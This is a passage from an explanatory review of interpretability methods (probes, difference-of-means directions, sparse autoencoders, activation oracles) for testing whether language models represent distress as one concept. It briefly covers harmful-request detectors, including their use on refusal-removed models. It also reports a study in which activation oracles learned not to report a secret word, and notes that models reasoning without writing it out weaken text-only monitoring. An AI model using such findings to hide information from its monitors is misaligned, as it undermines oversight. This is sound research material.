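This denoising also discards any information about the trait that lies along the removed components. The controls for pain mix frightening and annoying sentences with neutral ones, so unpleasantness may be one of the main ways they vary. If so, the corrected direction would contain less unpleasantness than the painful texts do. That would help distinguish pain from other bad states, but the direction wouldn't capture everything the painful texts have in common.

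Researchers still have to choose a layer, and picking the best-scoring one out of dozens favours layers that score well by chance. Tagliabue and colleagues used cross-validation, building the direction from most of the sentences, scoring the rest, and repeating this until every sentence had been held out. For the freely worded sentences, the AUC across 25 models was between 0.93 and 1.00 when they scored the final direction on the sentences used to build it, and between 0.91 and 1.00 on held-out sentences, so overfitting explains little of the separation.

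### The linear representation hypothesis

These methods all work best if the linear representation hypothesis is true. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, describe it as the view that concepts form linear subspaces of a model's representations. A linear subspace is a line, a plane or a flat region with more dimensions. If the model represents distress as a line, a dot product between an activation and the line's direction can measure the distress in a text, and adding some of that direction to an activation should make it represent more distress, whatever else it represents.

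A property can be present in activations without being linear. Suppose one number is 1 for pleasant words and 0 for unpleasant words, and another is 1 for sarcasm and 0 for sincerity. A customer who gives sarcastic praise (1, 1) or sincere criticism (0, 0) is displeased, while one who gives sincere praise (1, 0) or mock criticism (0, 1) is pleased. Both groups average (0.5, 0.5), so the difference of means is zero. No straight line separates the groups either, even though the two numbers together determine whether the customer is pleased. A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a concept. A successful probe shows that a linear read-out exists for the tested texts, which is less than the hypothesis claims.

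### What a successful probe shows

A probe can also succeed by learning a distinction that the model doesn't represent as a category. With a couple of thousand dimensions and 200 texts, a linear probe can almost always separate the texts it trains on, even if their labels are random. Accuracy on training texts is therefore very weak evidence that the model represents the category. Testing on new texts may not be strict enough if they contain the same words, because a probe for nouns and verbs, for example, could memorise that "table" is a noun and "eat" is a verb.

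In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to detect whether a probe succeeds by memorising words. They assigned each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could learn the labels only by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe scores 95% on real labels and 90% on random ones, memorisation could account for most of its success. A probe that scores 90% and 50% is more convincing, even though it is less accurate on the real labels.

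Wang and colleagues train a control probe alongside every real one to check for shortcuts. Studies of traits like pain rarely label individual words, so they tend to use held-out texts, matched control texts and comparisons with static word embeddings instead. None of these methods rules out every shortcut, because a property that all the painful texts share and all the controls lack will still be part of the direction the study finds.

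A model may not use the information that a probe reads. Ravichander and colleagues reported in 2021 that a probe can recover properties a model doesn't need for its task. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers now often change the activations and check whether the output changes. Wang and colleagues describe an early example by Elazar and colleagues, who used a probe to find a direction, removed it, and measured how much the model's performance dropped.

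Wang and colleagues add a test that leaves the activations unchanged. For each activation, they calculate the gradient of the model's prediction error, which is the direction in which a small change to the activation would increase the error fastest. They then measure what fraction of the gradients' squared length lies within the subspace a probe has found. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, a random line would contain 1/2,048 of the squared length on average. A line that contained 1/256 would have eight times as much as a random line, so its score would be log₂(8) = 3. They subtract the control probe's score and call the result Concept Energy.

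They tracked this through the training of two small models, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, for 12 properties such as part of speech and type of named entity. The first clear peak in Concept Energy came before the steepest rise in selectivity for 11 of the properties in the smaller model and 9 in the larger. Selectivity usually kept rising through training, whereas Concept Energy often fell after its peak or rose again later. A probe can therefore read a property equally well at two points in training even though the model's predictions depend on that property more at one point than at the other.

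### One trait, two directions

Research on harm provides the most detailed recent example of how little can be concluded from accuracy. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) looked for a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones in the internal activity of 12 small open-weight models. The models came from four families, each with a base model trained only to predict text, a version trained to follow instructions, and a version altered so that it no longer refuses requests.

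He built each direction from 100 harmful requests and 100 ordinary ones, used 50 more of each to choose the layer, and tested on the rest. He also tested on three collections he had not used before, two of harmful requests and one of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Before building the directions, he removed the final punctuation from all the requests, because every request in his main harmful collection ended with a full stop and almost none of the ordinary ones had any final punctuation. A classifier using only the last character had reached an AUC above 0.99.

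He then combined the activations at all positions by max-pooling, which takes the largest value of each number. If a request has two tokens with activations (1, 5) and (4, 2), the result is (4, 5). The difference of means on these pooled activations had an average AUC of 0.975 across the 12 models. He improved it slightly by adjusting the direction to maximise a smooth version of the AUC:

average over all pairs of σ(w·(x_harmful − x_harmless))

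The function σ, also used in the logistic probe, is nearly 1 when the harmful request scores much higher than the harmless one and nearly 0 when it scores much lower. The adjusted directions had an average AUC of 0.982 and were about 9 degrees from the differences of means. On the new harmful collections, the AUC was between 0.96 and 0.98.

The methods differ more in practice than in these figures. When the threshold was set so that 1% of harmless requests were flagged, the adjusted direction caught 80% of harmful requests and the difference of means caught 71%. ShieldGemma, a dedicated safety classifier with 9 billion parameters, had an AUC of 0.94 but caught only 30%.

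In the four instruction-following models, Llorente-Saguer also put the requests into the models' chat format and compared two ways of summarising the same activations: max-pooling, and taking only the last position before the model's reply begins. Both produced excellent detectors, with an average AUC of about 0.99, but the angle between their directions averaged 73 degrees (a cosine of about 0.3).

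This is far more overlap than two random directions would have, but it is low for two measurements of the same trait. The two read-outs of harmful intent were hardly more alike than Reblitz-Richardson's directions for six different moral concerns, which had a mean cosine of 0.26, though those came from a different model and set-up. Comparing directions for grief and for burns requires using the same layer, position and pooling for both, or the angle between them will partly reflect the method.

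The two directions also captured separate, narrow signals in the activations. When Llorente-Saguer removed the last-position direction from the recorded activations and fitted a new one, the AUC at the last position dropped by 0.19 to 0.40. For the max-pooled activations from the same layer, removing it changed the AUC by at most 0.02.

Two directions can separate the same groups perfectly and still be perpendicular. Suppose harmful requests are all near (3, 3) and harmless ones near (0, 0). The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) both separate them perfectly, although their cosine is 0. The model might use the first number to decide whether to help and the second to choose its tone, or it might use neither. Whenever one direction separates two groups with a margin, many others do too, because the direction can tilt slightly towards any other dimension without making a harmless text score higher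 than a harmful one. A high AUC rules out directions that don't separate the groups, but it usually leaves a wide range that do.

Llorente-Saguer doesn't decide whether his two directions reflect one feature or two. Max-pooling makes this harder to settle because it can combine numbers from different positions into a list that the model never had at any single position. This may account for some of the 73-degree angle between the directions.

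Training can also move a direction. In three of the families, the harm direction shifted by 17 to 39 degrees between the base model and the instruction-following one, and the base model's direction still worked well. In Gemma-3 it shifted by 73 degrees, and the base model's direction had an AUC of 0.92 on the instruction-following version, compared with 0.98 for a direction built from that version's own activations. The models that no longer refuse harmful requests still distinguished them from harmless ones internally, with AUCs within 0.003 of those for the models that do refuse.

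In the middle layers of the Qwen2.5 models, scoring activations by their dot product with a direction gave an AUC below 0.80. A method that used the angle between the activation and a direction, and so ignored the activation's length, kept the AUC above 0.95. This bears on the linear representation hypothesis because the information was present in those layers, but a dot product alone recovered it poorly.

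### Sparse autoencoders and the missing pain feature

A probe can find only what its builder looks for. A sparse autoencoder starts without a list of traits and splits each activation into parts. It is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions d₁, …, dₙ and approximates every activation as a weighted sum of them:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

The weights f can't be negative. Training rewards accurate approximations and penalises large weights or using many directions at once, so only a few weights are above zero for each activation. Each entry in the dictionary is called a feature, and a person or another language model labels it by reading the texts in which its weight is highest.

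If a model had a single concept of pain, it might appear as a feature in the dictionary. Tagliabue and colleagues searched for such a feature among the labelled features of Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 2 2B. They made 15 comparisons, such as all painful sentences against all controls, and took the 50 features that differed most in each. Of these features, 110 appeared in at least three comparisons, but none reliably tracked pain.

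Many of the features they found instead concerned emotional expression, unpleasantness in general, injury, escape or recovery. One labelled "the user is expressing a subjective emotional experience" appeared in 12 of the 15 comparisons. Of seven features with "pain" in their labels, only one was active, in one or two comparisons. Yet all three models continued the 20 sentences about physical pain with "Pain" every time. The models therefore had information about pain that the selected features didn't isolate.

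Tagliabue and colleagues give three possible reasons. Pain may be spread over features with other labels, it may lie along a direction that the autoencoder doesn't separate cleanly, or the models may have no distinct representation of pain and combine other representations when they write about it. They later found a pain direction in the same three models using the difference of means. This doesn't fully exclude the third possibility, because an average over five kinds of pain could be a mixture of other representations.

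Feature splitting is a further difficulty. When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same activations, one broad feature often splits into several narrow ones. The penalty on the weights can cause this even if the model has a shared component. Suppose every painful text contains a common part p, burns add a part b, and bereavements add a part g, where all three parts have length 1 and are perpendicular. A dictionary with entries for p, b and g describes a burn with two weights of 1, which total 2. A dictionary with one unit-length entry along p + b and another along p + g needs a single weight of √2, or about 1.41. Both describe the texts perfectly, but the penalty is smaller for the second. The second dictionary has a feature for burns and a feature for bereavement but none for pain, although p makes up half the squared length of each feature.

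A missing feature therefore doesn't show that a concept is missing, and the number of pain features depends partly on the size of the dictionary. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* says that teams who made such dictionaries for the same model got different results. It adds that features that had seemed precise often turned out to be vague, and that the dictionaries generally did no better than simpler methods at practical tasks such as detecting lies.

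Some researchers have gone back to studying the model's own neurons, whose number the researcher doesn't choose. *I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, discusses a claim by Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire that most neurons in large language models have one central concept. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative sides separately and estimated that about 90% had one main function. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that selected neurons detect harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons may be easier to interpret than the field had assumed, but any list of single neurons could still miss a concept spread across many of them.

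### Translating activations into sentences

Another approach is to train a language model to describe activations in words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used two copies of the model under study. One copy writes a short description of an activation, and the other reconstructs the activation from that description alone. They first trained both copies on summaries of texts, then trained them together to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible. The trained systems recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

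The descriptions can reveal things nobody thought to look for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the user had written anything that obviously suggested it. This led the team to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

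The descriptions also contain false statements, and these did not become rarer with more training. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentioned. Broad themes were more often correct than details, and statements that recurred at several positions were more likely to be true. Repeated mentions of grief across a passage are therefore better evidence than a single mention of a dead husband.

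These tools have a more basic limitation for testing whether a trait is unified. They might describe both a burn and a humiliation as "distress" simply because English has one word for both, even if the two activations had little in common. This would be another jingle fallacy, this time created by the tool. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that their method reports what an activation contains at one point and can't show the geometry of the representations. It can suggest which traits to study, but comparing them still requires directions.

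Activation oracles, a related tool, are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, such as "Is the user upset?". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their own oracles gave confident false answers, and that rewording a question could change the oracles' scores by 10 percentage points.

An oracle can also be worse at detecting a word if the model it was trained on had learned to keep that word secret. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-8B to play a guessing game in which each copy gave clues to a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without saying it. They then trained oracles on the activations of these copies. In the clearest case, oracles trained on a model with the same secret word named it 35% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different word and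 94% for an oracle trained on the original model. The effect was smaller for copies trained to refuse requests for the word.

Probes could still read the secret word inside the oracles that failed to name it, so the information had reached them. The oracles seem to have learned not to report something that was present throughout their training. If a model represented distress in almost every conversation, an oracle trained on its activations might likewise learn not to mention it, so the lack of a report would not show that distress was absent.

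*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain models completely to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it riskier to monitor only what they write. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

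## How to test whether several kinds of a trait share one representation

Averaging unrelated directions can produce a detector that looks almost perfect. Suppose texts about burns, bereavement, humiliation, guilt and failure each lie, on average, one unit from the control texts, each along its own direction, with all five directions perpendicular. Individual texts vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.1 in every dimension. Averaging the five directions and rescaling to length 1 gives (1, 1, 1, 1, 1)/√5. Texts of all five kinds score about 1/√5, or 0.45, along this direction, while control texts score about 0.

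When two groups of scores follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, the AUC is:

AUC = Φ(gap / (σ√2))

The gap is the difference between the two average scores, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. Here the AUC is Φ(0.45/0.14), which is above 0.99, even though the five kinds have nothing in common. If a researcher builds the direction from only four kinds and tests it on failure, texts about failure score 0 on average, like the controls, and the AUC drops to 0.5.

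Now suppose all five kinds share a common part of length 0.5, and each kind's own part shrinks to √0.75 (about 0.87) so that every direction still has length 1. Any two directions then have a cosine of 0.25. A direction built from four kinds gives the fifth an average score of 0.38, and the AUC is about 0.996.

Testing on a left-out kind therefore reveals a shared component but measures its size poorly. With the same noise, a cosine of 0.1 would give an AUC of 0.89, and any cosine above 0.5 would give more than 0.999. If the texts varied five times as much, a cosine of 0.25 would give an AUC of only 0.70.

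A high AUC also doesn't guarantee a useful detector. The direction built from four kinds gives texts of those kinds an average score of 0.66. A threshold halfway between that and the controls' average would detect nearly all texts of the four kinds, but only about 68% of texts of the fifth kind.

### Cosines between separately built directions

The size of the shared component is easier to estimate from the directions. A researcher builds one direction for each kind and computes the cosine for every pair. The average over all pairs is 0 in the first example and 0.25 in the second. But these directions are estimates, and their errors can change the cosine a great deal. If activations have d dimensions and the texts vary with standard deviation σ in each, the average of n texts has an error with a squared length of about σ²d/n. With 2,048 dimensions, a σ of 0.1 and 20 texts, this is 1.02. For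 the difference between two such averages, the squared length of the error is 2.05, about twice that of the true direction.

If the two kinds have separate control texts, the errors in their estimated vectors are unrelated. These errors make both vectors longer without adding to the dot product, so a true cosine of 0.25 appears as 0.25/3.05, or 0.08. If both kinds use the same 20 control texts, the error in the control average enters both vectors and adds 1.02 to the dot product. The cosine then appears as 0.42, and even two unrelated kinds would appear to have a cosine of 0.34. Each estimated vector would still separate new texts of its own kind from controls almost perfectly, so a good AUC doesn't mean the angles are accurate.

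Resampling can test whether a direction is stable. The researcher randomly draws texts from the training set, allowing repeats, then rebuilds the direction from them and computes its cosine similarity with the original. Reblitz-Richardson did this 200 times for each of his moral directions and counted a direction as stable if its average similarity was above 0.8. Nearly all directions in the middle and late layers passed, while most in the early layers fell slightly short.

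Resampling tends to make a direction look more stable than it is, because each new sample reuses the old texts. When 32 pairs are drawn with replacement from a set of 32, the sample contains about 64% of the originals on average. Resampling also can't reveal a quirk that all the texts share. Detecting one requires texts from another source. When Reblitz-Richardson rebuilt his directions from scenarios that other researchers had written, the cosine between the two versions of each direction was only 0.07 to 0.21, though the second set had just five texts per moral concern.

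Cosine similarity also depends on how the directions are built. In the first layer of one model, moral directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.22 when built from trained probes and 0.41 when built from differences of means on the same texts.

### How the baseline sets the answer

Even with perfect estimates, the cosine depends on what the researcher subtracts. Suppose activations have two numbers, and that they average (1, 1) for pain, (1, 0) for fear and (0, 0) for neutral texts. The fear direction, measured from neutral, is (1, 0). The cosine of pain with it depends on the baseline for pain:

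| Baseline for pain | Pain direction | Cosine with fear |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral texts | (1, 1) | 0.71 |
| Average of fear and neutral | (0.5, 1) | 0.45 |
| Fear texts | (0, 1) | 0 |

These figures depend on which texts pain is compared with, so none of them is the true one. The first includes everything that distinguishes pain from neutral texts, including plain unpleasantness. The last includes only what pain adds to fear, so it would be 0 even if pain and fear had a lot in common. The cosines of 0.58 and 0.12 that Tagliabue and colleagues found for pain and fear differ for the same reason, and using mixed controls for both directions lowered the cosine to 0.08.

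A test of unity can create a shared component where none existed if it subtracts a close neighbour, such as fear, from every kind of distress to isolate what is specific to distress. In the earlier example of five perpendicular kinds, suppose the controls are fear texts, which lie one unit away along a sixth perpendicular direction f. The direction for each kind is then its own part minus f. Each of these directions has a squared length of 2 and any two have a dot product of 1, so their cosine is 0.5, even though the kinds share only the absence of fear.

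The choice of controls can also spoil a test on a left-out kind. Suppose a direction built from four kinds minus fear gives fear texts a strongly negative score and the fifth kind a score of 0. The AUC for the fifth kind against fear texts would be close to 1, but against neutral texts, which also score 0, it would be 0.5. A researcher can catch this mistake by testing the direction against several sets of controls that were not used to build it.

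### What counts as a small cosine

In d dimensions, the typical cosine between two random directions is about 1/√d. With 2,048 dimensions, this is 0.022. A cosine of 0.1 is therefore 4.5 times the typical size and would almost never arise by chance, even though it looks negligible.

Random directions are a very weak baseline, however. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) notes that in a space with d dimensions, a random direction has an expected squared overlap of 1/d with any fixed direction, so a comparison with random directions reflects the number of dimensions rather than anything about the concept. In its tests, removing a concept's direction reduced the separation between texts by 66% on average, while removing random directions reduced it by about 1/d. Removing almost any direction slightly related to the concept would have reduced the separation more than removing random ones did.

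Directions built from real texts are also far from random, because they come from sentences with similar grammar and length and all involve subtracting some controls. Directions for unrelated concepts are therefore a better baseline than random ones, provided they are built with the same number of texts, the same type of controls and the same method.

Reblitz-Richardson's average cosine of 0.013 was for unrelated concepts (sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic), and each text had its own matched neutral counterpart. When he compared six non-moral concepts with a single pool of 40 neutral statements, the average rose to 0.53, twice the figure for his moral directions, which also used matched counterparts. Comparing several kinds of distress with one pool of neutral sentences is therefore likely to produce a large cosine whether or not the kinds are related.

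### Counting the dimensions

Researchers can also count how many dimensions a set of directions spans. They treat each direction as a data point, compute principal components, and count how many components it takes to explain 90% of the variance. The count seems to suggest one representation if it is low and several if it is high.

This test can miss what the kinds have in common, because computing principal components normally begins by subtracting the average of the directions, which removes any part that all the kinds share equally. In both of the opening examples, the five directions span four dimensions after this step, and they would still span four if every pair had a cosine of 0.95. Reblitz-Richardson's six moral directions spanned five dimensions at every layer, which is the maximum, and he notes that six random directions do the same. He takes the count as ruling out collapse, but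 the low cosines are better evidence for that.

If the researcher skips the subtraction, the share of the first component does depend on what the directions have in common. For k directions whose pairwise cosines are all c, this share is:

(1 + (k − 1)c) / k

For five kinds, the first component's share is 20% when the cosine between their directions is 0 and 40% when it is 0.25. The formula for this share depends only on the number of directions and their cosine, so a large first component adds no evidence beyond the average cosine. The shares Reblitz-Richardson observed matched the formula to within 0.01.

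### Training on some kinds and testing on another

In the simple case where every pair of kinds has a cosine of c, a direction built from k kinds gives a new kind an average score of:

c / √(c + (1 − c)/k)

When c is 0.25, the score is 0.25 after training on one kind and 0.38 after training on four, and it approaches 0.5 as the number of kinds grows. Averaging over more kinds dilutes what is specific to each, so what they share makes up more of the average. A detector that fails to transfer from one kind to another may therefore succeed after training on several.

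In a study of truthfulness, *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to distinguish correct from incorrect answers to questions about common misconceptions. On three other question sets, the probes' average AUC ranged from 0.39 to 0.66 across eight models. On a fourth set, HaluEval, their AUC was between 0.18 and 0.47, which is worse than guessing. But a probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. The cosine similarity between the two probes' directions had an absolute value of only 0.08.

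Cho and colleagues then trained probes on several sets together and tested them on a set left out of training. In the five models trained to follow instructions, the average AUC on the three other sets rose to between 0.73 and 0.91. Combining directions unrelated to the left-out set could not have produced this gain. The three older GPT-2 models gained at most 5 percentage points, so the same kinds of answers may share a component in one model and not in another.

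Successful transfer doesn't show that the shared component is specific to the trait. If texts about anger contained the same component as the five kinds of distress, the AUC for the left-out kind would be 0.996 against neutral texts and 0.5 against angry ones. Differences in length, vocabulary or author's style can also produce successful transfer.

### Removing a direction and refitting

A researcher can also remove a direction v of length 1 from every activation h and train a new probe on what remains:

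h′ = h − (h·v)v

If the new probe fails, v seems to have contained everything a linear probe could use. If it succeeds, the information was also present outside v. This helps check experiments that remove a direction to find out whether a model needs it, because some of the information may remain after the removal.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a simple example. Suppose a model stores a property y twice, as h = (y, y), and a probe reads only the first number. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, y), so a new probe can still read y perfectly from the second number. The model's performance will collapse if the rest of the model relies on the first number and stay the same if it relies on the second, so neither result shows whether the model needs y.

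The same thing happened in small models that he trained on tasks such as tracking the depth of nested brackets. After he removed one direction, a new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original in 58 of 60 cases. He then kept removing directions until probes did no better than chance or he reached his limit on removals. Removing all of these directions reduced the accuracy of two pretrained models by 71% and 89% relative to the original, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 3%.

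The outcome depends on which direction the researcher removes. In Jiang's example, the difference of means is along (1, 1), and removing that direction leaves (0, 0), so both copies of y disappear. Cho and colleagues searched for the direction whose removal most impairs detection, and removing it brought detection to chance in all five models they tested. They point out that for a yes-or-no property, removing one direction can be enough even if the signal has eight dimensions, so this result doesn't show that the signal has only one.

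The number of removals needed to erase a trait is not a reliable measure of how many dimensions it has. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) prove in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* that this number can change while the information stays the same. In their construction, a concept s and an irrelevant quantity n vary independently. If the activations are (s, n), a probe uses s, and removing s leaves only n, so the count is one.

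If a model instead stores the same information as (s + n, n), the concept s is the first number minus the second, so the probe's direction is (1, −1). Removing that direction leaves only variation along (1, 1), where the score is proportional to s + 2n. That score still has a correlation of 0.45 with s, so a second probe does better than chance and the count rises to two. In simulations by Jin and colleagues, the procedure stopped after one removal in all 20 runs with unmixed numbers, and took at least two removals in all 20 runs for each kind of mixing they tried.

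The most informative test of unity combines removal with transfer. If a researcher could remove exactly the part that the five kinds of distress have in common, each kind would still have its own part. Refitting a separate probe for each kind would not reveal the change, because each probe would still be almost perfect. But a probe trained on four kinds would no longer detect the fifth.

### Concepts that need more than one dimension

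All of these tests assume that one direction can represent each kind, which may be too simple. Cho and colleagues found that they could read correctness most easily from two to eight dimensions, depending on the model. They also swapped part of the activation between a correct and an incorrect answer to find out how many dimensions affect the model's judgement. Swapping one to five dimensions worked best.

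A group of dimensions could still represent several separate concepts rather than one. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition that distinguishes these cases. A multi-dimensional feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of its axes splits it into two parts that either vary independently or never occur together, and irreducible otherwise. For example, a representation of location could be reducible because latitude and longitude may vary independently. A representation of dog breeds that gives each breed its own axis could also be reducible, because a dog has only one breed.

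By this definition, five kinds of distress are reducible, like the dog breeds, if each has its own direction and no two occur in the same text. Adding the same component to all five doesn't change that, because shifting the axes cancels it. A trait could therefore have a shared component without being irreducible, or the reverse.

The best-known candidates for irreducible features are the days of the week and the months of the year. Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange them in circles, in calendar order. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to work out, for example, which day comes two days after Monday.

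The simpler tests can miss a shared representation when the kinds are arranged in a circle. Suppose seven days are evenly spaced around a circle and a researcher measures each one from the centre. The average cosine between them is −1/6. The average of the directions for Monday to Saturday points directly away from Sunday, so a detector trained on those six days would score Sunday below the centre. These results would suggest that the days have nothing in common. But if the researcher measured the same seven days from texts that don't mention a day, they might share a large component.

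Activations can be arranged in a circle without every point on the circle having a meaning. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved activations in an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B around the weekday circle in equal steps. Activations in later layers and the output changed little near each day and rapidly between days, so the model behaved as though it had seven separate states. Time of day, which might have filled the gaps, shifted activations by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of a similar size to those from time of day.

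Other concepts seem to vary continuously. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that representations of colour and temperature follow curves, and that a model's output changes smoothly along them. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) finds that a model's estimates of numerical quantities also have strongly curved representations, and concludes that purely linear descriptions are often inadequate. If distress varied along such a curve from grief to humiliation, a straight line between the two could pass through activations that the model never produces. A low cosine similarity between the directions for two kinds of distress is therefore evidence against a shared direction, but the two could still belong to one curved representation.

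### A transfer test on grammaticality

*Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models* (Li and Kim, 2026) reports one of the most careful transfer tests so far. A sentence can be ungrammatical for many reasons, such as a verb that doesn't agree with its subject or a pronoun that refers to the wrong noun. The paper tests whether 25 models, with between 14 million and 14 billion parameters, represent these errors in a common way.

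One study used 40 sets of sentence pairs, such as "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump", with each set covering one type of error. For each set, the researchers built a probe from the difference between the mean activations for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, then tested it on all 40 sets. They did this with activations from the word where the error becomes clear, the end of the sentence, and the word just before the error, where no probe should succeed. They counted a probe as successful only if it was significantly more accurate than probes built with shuffled labels and beat them by at least 5 percentage points.

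Probes often worked on grammatical phenomena they had not been trained on. Excluding all tests within the same phenomenon reduced the proportion of successful probes by an average of only 4.1% at the word with the error and 2.2% at the end of the sentence. Accuracy was still higher within a phenomenon than across phenomena, by 14.0% at the word with the error and 6.6% at the end of the sentence. Larger models generally did better. At the end of the sentence, the success rate ranged from 8% in the smallest model to 94% in Llama-3.1-8B.

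Li and Kim then checked other explanations for the probes' success. Because ungrammatical sentences are usually less probable, Li and Kim trained some probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. This lowered average accuracy by at most 3.2 percentage points in any model. Testing on implausible sentences lowered it by an average of 1.1 points. Similar length and vocabulary explained some of the differences in accuracy between sets, but not the probes' overall success.

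In their most revealing check, they took each grammaticality direction and removed the part that lay along directions for other properties, such as plausibility, truth and emotional arousal. The probes worked about as well as before. When they instead removed the part along the average of 26 other grammaticality directions, the probes' accuracy fell to chance. The accuracy therefore depended on something that the grammatical errors shared with one another but not with those other properties.

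The shared component may still be modest. Beating shuffled labels by 5 points is a low threshold, and among the five strongest models, successful probes were right about 67% of the time on English sentences. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar transfer with a different method. The researchers trained probes on sentences with randomly inserted, deleted or shuffled words, then tested them on benchmarks of real grammatical errors. In the larger of the two Gemma-2 models they tested, a probe trained only on English also worked in six other languages, with AUCs from 0.65 in Russian to 0.83 in Swedish.

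Distress is harder to test in this way than grammatical errors are. Changing one word can make a grammatical sentence ungrammatical and leave nearly everything else the same, so the original sentence is an obvious control. As Tagliabue and colleagues note, pain has no clean opposite, since not being in pain is different from being calm or cheerful. For the same reason, a sentence about a funeral has no single obvious control.

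## How language models represent distress among other emotions

When an emotion has no obvious control, researchers can compare it with the average of many other emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues did this for 171 emotion words in their study of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The list includes "distressed", near-synonyms such as "upset" and "troubled", stronger words such as "tormented" and "miserable", and words for particular kinds of distress, such as "grief-stricken" and "humiliated". The word closest to physical pain is "hurt".

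### From 171 words to 171 vectors

Claude wrote the texts itself. For each emotion, the researchers asked for 1,200 short stories about a character who felt it, 12 on each of 100 topics. The prompt banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the feeling through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and setting. In one story for "desperate", a man whose rent cheque has bounced keeps refreshing his bank balance and takes his games console to a pawn shop. The topics were the same for every emotion, so an eviction notice comes up as often in the "calm" stories as in the "desperate" ones.

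The researchers then ran the stories through the model and averaged the activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. The vector for an emotion e is:

v(e) = (mean activation of stories about e) − (mean activation across all 171 emotions)

They also removed the main directions along which emotionally neutral dialogues vary, much as Tagliabue and colleagues did for pain. Most of their results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

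Subtracting the average removes what all the stories have in common and shrinks anything that only some of them share. Suppose 43% of the words had the same distress component. The average would contain 43% of that component, so after subtraction the distress words would keep 57% of it and every other word would have −43%. "Calm" could then have a negative cosine with "distressed" even if the calm stories merely lacked distress.

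### Where the distress words fall

Sofroniew and colleagues sorted the vectors into ten clusters with k-means, a method that groups nearby vectors together. Most of the distress words are in two clusters. The one they call Fear and Overwhelm contains "distressed", "upset" and "disturbed", along with "terrified" and "anxious" but also "puzzled" and "amazed". The other, Despair and Shame, contains "troubled", "hurt", "miserable", "tormented" and "grief-stricken". Words for humiliation are split between the two, with "mortified" and "embarrassed" in the first and "humiliated" in the second.

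The paper's colour-coded grid of cosines between emotions shows that near-synonyms point in similar directions, while joy and sadness point in opposite ones. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) applies the same procedure to Gemma 2 27B, a Google model trained only to predict text, and reports some cosines as numbers. Hollowell had Claude write 205,200 new stories. He read 300 of them and judged that 298 clearly depicted the intended emotion. In Gemma, "afraid" has a cosine of 0.987 with "scared" and 0.933 with "terrified".

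General distress is less distinct than fear. The vectors for "distressed", "upset" and "troubled" are among the shortest of the 171, so their stories are unusually close to the average emotional story. Hollowell also measured how far each emotion's stories stand out from ordinary text along their own vector. The median was 2.08 standard deviations, but "troubled", "upset", "unhappy" and "hurt" were all below 1.2. He suggests that general language about distress is common in ordinary text. The method may also contribute. More than half of the 171 emotions are on the unpleasant side in Gemma, so subtracting the average probably removes some of what the unpleasant ones share.

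Gemma reproduced the main split, with "distressed" and "upset" among the fear words and "troubled", "hurt" and "miserable" among the words for low mood. All three humiliation words were grouped with guilt. The exact boundaries between clusters mean little, though. When Hollowell repeated the clustering from 50 random starting points, agreement between runs averaged 0.686, where 1 means identical and 0 means no better than chance. K-means would also divide a continuous cloud of vectors into clusters.

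The results fit best with Claude representing distress as a region of unpleasant emotions that has a fearful side and a sorrowful side. A general scale of unpleasantness is too simple, because the component that tracks valence accounts for only about 27% of the variation among the vectors and can't by itself separate panic from grief. The evidence doesn't support a single concept of distress either, because the distress words are spread over two clusters. Sofroniew and colleagues did not test whether the two sides share anything besides unpleasantness. That would require removing valence, building a direction from the fearful side, and checking whether it detects grief but not anger.

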